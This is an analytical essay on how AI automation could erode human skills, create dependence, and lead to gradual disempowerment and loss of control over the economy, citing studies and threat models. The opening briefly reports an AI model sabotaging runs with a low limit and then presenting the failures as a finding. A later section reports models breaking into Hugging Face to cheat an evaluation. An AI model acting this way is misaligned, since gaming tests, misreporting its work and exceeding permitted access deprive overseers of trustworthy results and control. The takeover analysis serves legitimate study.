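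Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested how close AI is to doing its employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October results. Six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee, and every piece of work they produced would have needed revision or rejection. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

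Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested met Epoch's employee standard, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's index of AI benchmarks. High benchmark scores therefore don't show that a firm can stop checking a model's work.

Other evidence points to faster change. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Cheaper AI makes the $2 for a human reviewer a larger part of the cost of each decision. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the newest model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. If the resulting mistakes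 are also harder to spot, reviewers will catch a smaller share of them, and firms will have less reason to pay for review even where the mistakes are serious.

Firms may suddenly delegate particular tasks to AI even while adoption across the economy is slow. A model that meets 65% of Epoch's requirements takes over none of the work, and one that meets 90% may still need a person to find and fix the rest. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Today's low adoption rates are therefore a poor guide to how quickly firms will hand over a task once AI can do it well enough.

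## How reliance on AI can erode human skill

Once a firm hands a task to AI, its employees stop practicing it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to end in enfeeblement, with humanity unable to run its civilization without AI. The term covers three losses that each need separate evidence: people may forget skills they once had, newcomers may never learn them, and organizations may lose the staff and procedures they would need to work without AI.

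Skills fade when people stop using them. An accountant who has prepared tax returns for 20 years may grow slower and less alert after a few years of approving returns that an AI system prepared. To measure this, researchers would test the same accountants' unaided work before and after their firm adopted AI, and compare the results with those of accountants who never used it.

Trainees who join the firm later may never learn tax law well, because they learn it largely by preparing simple returns and correcting their own mistakes, and AI can take over both. Researchers can measure the effect by giving AI to a random half of a group of learners and later testing everyone without it.

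An accounting firm can lose the ability to prepare tax returns even if every accountant remembers how, because it may have dismissed most of them, stopped updating its checklists and closed its training program. The firm could test this by switching the AI off for a day and counting the returns its staff complete.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why there is little evidence on whether AI keeps people from learning new skills. Data on AI adoption cover many workers but mostly show people using skills they already have. Controlled experiments can test whether people learn new skills, but only on a small scale.

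### Doctors who use AI for half their work

The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large intestine with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, then switched it on or off according to the date. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterward, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations done without AI, about a fifth less often. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

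Lost skill is only one possible explanation. Each of these doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. The doctors also had far more work. After Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, so it's unknown whether they hurried.

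The results with AI are puzzling too. In randomized trials, AI usually raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI, less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Either working with AI had made the doctors less careful even while it was helping them, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The rate fell most at the two centers that had started with the highest rates, as it would if those rates had been high partly by chance. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, also considers differences between the two patient groups a major concern.

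Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, was also part of a Norwegian team that planned its test in advance. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more:

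| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the beginning. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp at the end were plausibly between 24% lower and 12% higher. The Polish estimate of 31% lower odds falls outside that range, though the two studies counted different growths. The Norwegian result is less reassuring about the inexperienced doctors, because about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Two of them also did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

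Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in the Polish study may last only while doctors use AI for part of their work. If so, it is a lapse of attention that a hospital can reverse, although many hospitals will use AI for only some examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. One study is not enough to conclude that AI makes experienced doctors lose their skills.

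### Pilots and the autopilot

Airline pilots have long worked with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at these mental tasks.

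Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found more damage to hand-flying skills in *Flying the Needles* (2016). They asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Both studies fit the idea that people keep a skill as long as they use it, but neither tested pilots before and after they began to rely on automation, so some pilots may never have flown better.

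The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how a lack of skill can turn a brief fault into a disaster. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The sensors recovered within about a minute, but the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The crew never recognized the stall, and all 228 people on board died. According to the French investigators, the copilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The crash may therefore have resulted from missing training as much as from skills that had faded.

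Flying nevertheless became much safer in the decades when automation spread. Passengers can be safer even if pilots lose some skill, as long as the automation rarely fails and the pilots can cope when it does.

### Learners who skip the practice

The evidence is stronger that AI can keep people from learning skills in the first place, because researchers can randomly assign who uses it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand high school students practiced mathematics with one of two AI tutors or without AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower once they had to work without the chatbot. The other tutor, instructed to protect learning by giving hints, raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later loss. Both tutors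 used GPT-4, so the harm came from how the tutor answered.

Evidence from programming is more relevant to human oversight, because programmers increasingly check code that AI has written. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Afterward, everyone took a quiz without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a supervisor of AI most needs. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

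The AI group did not even save a significant amount of time. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
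| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked the AI for explanations learned about as much as those without AI, or more. But these groups were tiny, and people chose their own methods, so the more curious programmers may have both asked better questions and learned more. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month with the library.

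A few minutes of using AI can lower people's later performance without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems and gave half of them a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, the chatbot group solved 57% of the last three problems, while the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could stay in the chatbot group by copying its answers. In a second experiment, the researchers screened everyone in advance, and the gap was smaller. The chatbot group solved 71% and the others 77%. The chatbot group also skipped more problems in the first experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant in the second.

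Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, but the chatbot group had missed a dozen chances to practice. Some may also have stopped trying when the help was removed, since Liu and colleagues paid people the same however well they did. In the second experiment, those who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was removed.

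### People who do better afterward

AI can also leave people more skilled. The economist David Autor and colleagues gave an AI drafting tool to a randomly chosen group of patent lawyers for three months. The study included 133 lawyers from 11 US firms, according to the newsletter The Signal. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* describes how outside raters judged the work without knowing who had used AI. On a final task without AI, lawyers who had used the tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move an average lawyer above about 63% of their colleagues.

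Senior lawyers made nearly all of that gain. Juniors did no better on average, but more of them produced either good or poor work. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), Autor and colleagues think this split arose because AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Someone who already knows what a good patent looks like can learn from an AI draft, while a beginner may only copy it.

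A trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota is more encouraging about beginners. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who had used AI to pull together legal materials later did better than a comparison group at applying the rules without AI. The researchers had expected the opposite. As the blog Midwest Frontier AI points out, the comparison group had also used AI, but only for a final edit, so the trial compares two ways of using it.

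Yao also reviews evidence from a call center, where employees who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they first used it. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to think, and training against one raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

Yao's own study follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. It infers AI use from signs in their practice records, such as starting to solve more problems at the first attempt. On an open website where anyone could use AI, programmers with more of these signs improved slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain. Programmers who had qualified for contests that ban AI showed no clear loss, and some newer entrants whose records shifted toward these signs did better in the contest. The measure is shaky, because a programmer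 who improves without AI will also solve more problems at the first attempt. But the result fits the idea that a test without AI rewards people who use AI to learn.

### Organizations that stop training

A firm can benefit from AI while reducing its future supply of experts. Junior employees have traditionally covered part of the cost of their training by doing simple work. In a hypothetical example, a trainee costs a law firm $60,000 a year and does work worth $50,000, so the firm pays $10,000 a year to train a future partner. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, hiring the trainee costs $55,000 more than using AI.

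Competition makes this worse. A firm that trains people pays a cost that its rivals avoid, and it may lose the benefit if a rival offers the trainees a higher salary once they are skilled. This links competition to lost skill more directly than the fading of individual abilities does, because those abilities would fade at a monopoly too.

There are early signs of such a change. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported from US payroll records that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring may explain part of the fall. Newcomers who keep their jobs can also get less practice. Yao describes how robotic surgery let an expert at a console do most of an operation alone, so trainees took less part and some had to find unapproved ways to learn.

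Organizations can lose skills even without automation. In the 2000s the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons needed more of a material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The agency had the money, time and living scientists it needed to relearn the process, but doing so cost $69 million and delayed the refurbishment of a warhead by about a year.

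### From weaker workers to a helpless civilization

Enfeeblement requires a much larger loss than any experiment has measured. If an effect as large as Shen and Tamkin's, about 0.74 standard deviations, lowered the skill of every learner in a profession for their whole careers, the share of people who reach the level of today's top 10% would drop to about 2%, assuming ability follows a bell curve. A profession of a million people would have about 22,000 such experts instead of 100,000. That would be a serious loss, and hospitals or power companies might struggle to fill their most difficult jobs, but the remaining experts could still write textbooks and teach.

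A whole civilization would lose its know-how only if people almost entirely stopped training experts. A law firm's incentive to hire fewer trainees tends to reduce training, but that incentive would weaken as experts became scarce and their salaries rose, unless AI could do the experts' work too. The 2023 argument depends on AI eventually being able to do so. We can't tell from the studies above whether it will, because they all concern people who still had a reason to learn.

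Critics can reply that people have always depended on specialists, but this objection holds only if AI replaces some specialists rather than nearly all of them. Hardly anyone who takes antibiotics could make them, and nobody calls patients enfeebled for that. Those specialists are people, though, so a patient who distrusts one chemist can ask another, and humanity as a whole still knows how to make the drug.

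Automation also creates demand for new skills. Accounting software, for example, moved accountants from adding up figures to planning taxes. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that the effect of automating a task depends on whether the remaining work needs more expertise or less. An accountant's remaining work needs more expertise when software does the arithmetic, but it would need less if AI answered the hard questions and left the accountant to type in the receipts.

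People often cite mental arithmetic as a skill whose loss did little harm. In 2003 Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies of calculators in schools and found that calculator use did not hinder students' mathematical skills. Calculators are a limited precedent for AI, though, because the user still decides what to calculate and can often see that an answer is absurd, whereas an AI system that chooses a patient's treatment also takes over the judgment.

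Aviation offers the best evidence that training can preserve important skills that are rarely used. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration told US airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings, and gave them until 2019 to comply. Because the rule covered every US airline, none could save money by skipping the training. Without such a rule, competition encourages companies to reduce training, as it did when Boeing promised airlines that 737 MAX pilots would need no simulator time. Aviation is therefore weak evidence that competing firms would preserve rarely used skills by choice.

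People may lose control to AI even if they keep their skills. Chess players have studied with computers for decades and know far more about the game than earlier champions did. Yet even a grandmaster can seldom tell whether a computer's strange move is a mistake. If AI surpasses people by as much in medicine or engineering, a fully trained expert might be unable to check its work. This possibility weakens the 2023 argument's emphasis on lost know-how.

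### What it costs to switch off

People are dependent on AI when they would lose more by no longer using it than they can accept. The size of that loss depends mostly on how much they lose each day without the system and how many days pass before people can take over its work. Suppose a port finds a fault in the AI system that routes its containers and expects $50 million of damage if it leaves the system running. Each day without the system costs $2 million. If a trained crew can take over in three days, the port loses $6 million by switching the system off, so it does. But if it must first spend 200 days hiring and training a crew, it would lose $400 million, so it leaves the faulty system on.

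In this way, lost skill could reduce control long before anyone forgets everything. The port's managers can still stop the system at any time, but they no longer have a good reason to. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same of AI in power grids or the internet, where people may not accept the unreliability that comes with an easy off switch. If a hospital stopped its system, the losses each day would include patients' lives.

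A manual fallback can fail because it is too small, as Southwest Airlines found in December 2022. A winter storm disrupted so many flights that the software it used to reassign crews couldn't keep up, so employees began matching pilots and flight attendants to aircraft by hand. They knew how to do it, but new cancellations kept undoing their work, and crew members waited for hours on the phone to report where they were. Southwest cut its schedule to about a third for several days so that it could start again. It canceled 16,900 flights, stranded more than two million passengers and lost about $800 million that quarter.

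Southwest used ordinary scheduling software, not an AI agent, and its staff had not lost their skill. The airline had too few people to do the software's work by hand on a bad day. It could at least stop flying while it recovered, and many stranded passengers could switch to other airlines, which had mostly recovered within days. If every airline had relied on the same failed system, those passengers would have had no other airline to switch to.

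The time needed to retrain depends heavily on how many experts remain. Suppose a grid needs 200 people to run it by hand, and each qualified person can train one other per year. If 40 are left, there will be 80 after one year, 160 after two and enough after three. If five are left, it will take six years. If none are left, the first new operators will have to teach themselves from old manuals, as the engineers who remade Fogbank did, while keeping the grid running every day.

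## From dependence to loss of control over the economy

People could depend completely on AI and still direct it, as they do with electricity grids. No city could switch off its grid for long without people dying, but people still decide who runs it and what it may charge, and a regulator can fine or replace a bad operator. Control is harder to exercise when people have lost skills and switching a system off would do great harm, but dependence alone does not show that humanity would lose control of AI.

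According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence over where civilization is heading and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI or temporary delegation to it isn't enough. A bank that lets AI approve its loans falls far short of that if its directors can still change the lending rules or bring back human loan officers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Airline passengers, for example, choose where to go even though they can't fly the aircraft.

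People influence the economy as workers, customers, owners and voters. Several accounts describe how they might lose this influence, but all are weakest in explaining why the owners of AI would lose theirs.

### An economy that no longer trades with people

Andrew Critch and David Krueger gave an early account of how people could lose control of the economy in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* in 2020. They imagined idealistic founders setting up autonomous corporations, run by AI systems without human managers, to make industries such as finance and manufacturing more efficient. Other autonomous corporations then move into mining, oil drilling and forestry and supply the first group with raw materials. Critch and Krueger thought that mass unemployment would be bleak but would not in itself threaten human survival. The danger begins once a group of these companies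 needs nothing from people, because strikes and boycotts would no longer affect them.

The companies could harm people without anyone intending it. They might use up resources or produce waste on a scale that people can't survive, since humans can live only in a narrow range of conditions. The machine economy would have no overall designer to make it safe. In a 2024 essay quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Critch later estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control and die out as a result. This is a personal estimate, and few other researchers have given one for this scenario.

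Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Economists might argue from this principle, called comparative advantage, that people will always have something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee them a living wage. If an AI system can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for 50 cents, no firm will pay the bookkeeper more than 50 cents for it. If AI companies also bid up the price of land and energy, the bookkeeper may be unable to afford food.

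ARCHES clearly describes what a complete loss of leverage would look like, but it says less about why the people who founded and funded these companies would let them go so far.

### Whether competition spreads selfish AI

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would take this choice away from people. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three conditions. Developers build many different models and base new ones on those that did well, and customers adopt some models far more widely than others.

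Hendrycks calls an AI system selfish if it behaves in ways that help it spread at people's expense, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies may copy it.

Even a small advantage can make one type of agent the majority if selection continues for long enough. If 1% of agents follow the looser rule and companies copy them 10% more often than other agents in each generation, they become the majority after 49 generations. This would take about half a century with one generation a year, but less than a year with one a week. Hendrycks expects AI generations to be very short. But if fines and lost customers made companies copy these agents 10% less often, they would nearly disappear.

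Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that AI development is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild. People use foresight to choose which systems to copy, and they can choose obedient ones, as farmers chose docile cattle. Even fierce competition need not favor selfish AI if buyers want obedient systems. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become selfish if they "went feral" and reproduced without human control. Boudry defended the critique again in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

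The domestication argument is convincing for traits that buyers can see, as a farmer can see that a bull is dangerous, but a company may not notice that its agent hides mistakes. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, which no customer had asked them to do, and OpenAI acted against this behavior only after finding out. The argument also assumes that people keep doing the selecting. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to develop other AI systems and influence which ones spread, so people would do less of the selecting.

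### Why governments might not step in

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described an "erosion of control" that doesn't require selfish AI. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper follows the same steps as the 2023 dependence argument, in which business moves too fast for managers and people eventually lose their skills. By then, according to the paper, nobody can separate markets and infrastructure from AI without risking collapse.

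Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this to the power grid. The comparison supports their point about dependence but not their conclusion about control, since people depend on power grids and still direct them. Engineers understand a grid well enough to change it piece by piece. The main question is whether people would understand an AI-run economy that well, and the comparison gives no evidence either way.

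Their account adds a reason why governments might not step in to end the race between firms. A country that removed AI from its armed forces would be vulnerable to countries that hadn't, so its government has its own reason to keep relying on AI. This explains why a government might keep using AI, but not why it would lose control. Armies already depend on aircraft and satellites but still take orders from elected leaders.

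### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, including Krueger, offers the fullest argument. It first explains why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions have needed people. Companies needed workers fit enough to work and customers with wages to spend, and governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

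This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has always had it. If AI does the work, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people. Deliberate control also weakens, because a strike has little effect if the strikers are easy to replace.

Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to three parts of society, beginning with the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and people earn most of the money they spend by working. If that income moves to the owners of AI, or to AI systems that make their own purchases, companies will produce less of what ordinary people want. Regulation could speed up the change, because employers pay payroll taxes and must follow safety and minimum-wage laws for human workers but not for AI.

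At first, people might grow richer while having less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't reliably meet their basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains they depend on. Some goods could still be plentiful, so a person might have endless AI entertainment but be unable to afford a home.

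Governments would also need people less. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would lose little revenue if its citizens were badly educated. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not refuse, and better surveillance could let the state stop a protest before it starts. Laws may become too complex for citizens to use without AI if AI drafts and interprets them. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what the state does.

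Culture, which Kulveit and colleagues define to include beliefs and values, has always needed people to hold it and pass it on. A belief system that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that create, spread and respond to ideas could remove this limit. As an early example, Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", the hostile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other developers could later imitate it after a few lines of prompting. This is a modest example, because Sydney spread mainly through people who found it interesting.

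People could start to lose influence before AI replaces any of them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone even if the results reflect their values poorly. A campaign writer who lets AI draft every speech might keep the job and produce more speeches than a rival who works alone, but the speeches would gradually stop reflecting the writer's views.

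Problems in the economy, the state and culture could make one another worse. If AI takes people's jobs, the obvious remedy is for the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would give the government economic leverage over its citizens, who used to have leverage over it. People might also ask the government to protect them from manipulative AI content, which would give it more power over what they read. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

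### What Kulveit and colleagues added

The 2023 Overview already contained much of this, including firms forcing one another to automate, people depending on the owners of AI, and a slide into dependence without a coup. Its argument about corporations included little about how the state or culture would change, and almost nothing about how changes in one would weaken the other. Kulveit and colleagues made these connections central to their argument.

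*Gradual Disempowerment* also gives a different reason for the loss of control. In the 2023 Overview, people lose control because they lose their know-how, and the "Autonomous Economy" story ends in catastrophe because competition has spread selfish traits among AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could keep all their skills and every AI system could follow its instructions, yet people would still lose control if nobody needed those skills and the instructions came from institutions that no longer had to care about people. This argument is harder to answer with better technical safety, because a perfectly obedient AI system would still serve a company that has no use for people.

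### How workers lose bargaining power

Workers can bargain because it is expensive to do without them. Suppose a company loses $1 million for every day its warehouse workers are on strike. If AI and robots can do 90% of their work, a strike costs the company $100,000 a day, so the company can hold out ten times as long for the same total loss. The workers have lost bargaining power even if the company hasn't dismissed anyone.

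In 2023, Hollywood writers struck for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI in scriptwriting. They had bargaining power because the studios still needed them. AI might later make writers easier to replace, and a union that waits until AI can write an acceptable script will have much less bargaining power.

Labor's share of income is the part of the economy's income that people earn by working. Kulveit and colleagues write that it has stayed near 60% of US output for more than a century. A narrower measure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers only nonfarm businesses, has been less stable. It was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century but fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the main cause. But the decline shows that workers can lose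 part of their share without losing their political rights.

Evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed. US payroll records show that employment has fallen for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, relative to other workers, but Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the overall mix of jobs had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours through 2024, ruling out average effects larger than 2%. These studies mostly cover chatbots that helped people with their work, so they are weak evidence about the far more capable agents of 2026.

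Rising wages wouldn't be reassuring either. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow for years and then collapse before AI can do every task. At first, cheap AI makes the tasks that still need people more valuable. Once few of those tasks remain, too many people compete for them and wages fall. The model is plausible but hard to test with wage data, because it fits both rising and falling wages.

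Kulveit and colleagues suggest more useful measures, including AI's share of the economy, separate from labor and capital, and the number of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Sources of government revenue are also worth tracking. In 2024 the US government got about 84% of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. Some of that was tax on investment income, but a state that gets so much of its money from paychecks still has a strong reason to want its citizens employed.

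### What oil states show

A *rentier state*, which gets its income largely from a resource such as oil, is the nearest existing example of a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence that governments become less responsive when they need their citizens less. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI models, makes the same comparison and states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

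That claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, high-income countries that spend oil money on public jobs and free health care for their citizens. Their citizens lack political power much more than they lack goods, so the two countries are better examples of relative than of absolute disempowerment.

The link between oil and autocracy is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals did not generally promote dictatorship. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. If AI income affects governments as oil income does, countries with strong democratic institutions might keep them. But even oil states need people as soldiers, police officers and officials, so there is no precedent for a government that needs no human workers.

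Retired people are a better counterexample. They do little paid work, yet the United States paid about $1.5 trillion in Social Security benefits in 2024, and politicians of both parties are afraid to cut those benefits. Votes can evidently protect people who do little paid work. But retired people also have allies among workers, who expect to retire and would have to support their parents if the benefits were cut. If AI did nearly all the work, these allies would have little labor to withhold either.

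### Why owners might stay in charge

The most obvious objection is that shareholders, not AI systems, own companies and can appoint new directors, while voters can choose a government that changes the law. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) rely on this in their proposal for "A-corps", companies that AI systems would run but identifiable people would own. They expect critics to say that such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment.

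They answer that someone will receive the profits from automation, and that these could otherwise go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. Voters could also ban AI from critical industries, or allow an A-corp to grow only if it had a record of trustworthy behavior. These powers are sensible, but they depend on votes and laws still working as they do now, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

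Arbel and colleagues also mention in a footnote one way control could pass from owners to AI. An owner might let the AI managers of a successful company spend some of its money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. If that made the managers perform better, rival owners would have a reason to offer the same. The owners could keep their legal rights while AI systems decided how to spend a growing part of their companies' money.

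*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the sharpest criticism. It accepts that states may neglect their citizens once citizens' labor loses its value, but argues that power would then pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. If AI does what these people want, it is hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose power too. The paper presents coups carried out with AI, which could concentrate power even further, as a greater concern.

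Most people would have lost their influence either way, but if a few people control the economy, they can still change its direction, and others can try to persuade or remove them. If nobody controls it, even the richest shareholder can't stop it from making the planet unlivable. The 2023 Overview concluded that humanity would no longer be in effective control. A takeover by a few people would bring about the inequality it warned about but wouldn't fit that conclusion, because those people would still be in control.

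Other writers don't expect the owners to remain in control. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes the loss of control as the default outcome even if developers manage to make AI serve its users. People would voluntarily give AI systems more and more power until the systems controlled the future, and humanity would probably not survive for long. Supporting this claim requires explaining why people who could take the power back wouldn't.

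### The price of keeping control

Defenders of the gradual account answer that AI will mostly serve institutions, not individuals. A chief executive keeps power only by doing roughly what keeps the company competitive. A board can dismiss one who refuses a profitable plan, even if every director privately dislikes the plan. An AI system that faithfully serves the company would follow the plan too.

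Critics reply that obedient AI would also make owners better informed. A shareholder could ask an AI adviser where a policy was leading, and a good adviser would warn them before they lost control. Such warnings would help people who hadn't noticed the danger more than people who knew about it but would fall behind competitors if they stopped alone, as several AI executives already say of themselves.

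How much owners would have to give up depends on the cost of keeping control. Imagine two companies that start at the same size. One insists that people make its main decisions, and the other leaves everything to AI and therefore grows faster. The table shows how large a share of their combined size the first company would have later, using invented growth advantages:

| Yearly advantage of the company without human control | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
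|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 45% | 38% |
| 5% | 38% | 27% | 8% |
| 10% | 28% | 13% | 1% |

At 1%, the careful company would still be a major power after half a century, and its owners could use that power to press for rules that bind both companies. At 10%, they would have little influence within a generation. Owners do face the same competition as everyone else, but that competition leads to a loss of control only if human decisions are expensive. Nobody has measured this cost for a whole company. It might be small if people set the goals and leave the details to AI, and large if markets move as fast as high-frequency trading.

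Owning shares also protects people only if those shares keep their value relative to the rest of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was enormously wealthy when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich, so this is another case of relative disempowerment. People who own little have less protection. The richest 10% of US households own roughly 90% of household-held stock, and the poorer half own about 1%.

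### Sharing the wealth

Money need not be the obstacle to supporting people without jobs. If AI made the US economy ten times as large, it would produce about $300 trillion a year. A 5% tax on that would be enough to pay every resident about $44,000 a year. Even a fairly selfish elite might agree to this, since it would keep 95% of a much larger economy.

A payment can keep people alive and comfortable, but it doesn't restore the bargaining power they had as workers. Recipients can't threaten to stop working if the government cuts it. They would have to rely on votes, courts and the goodwill of whoever controls the AI systems. Property such as shares in a public fund would be harder to take away than a yearly payment, but a government that no longer feared its citizens could change the law and take the property too.

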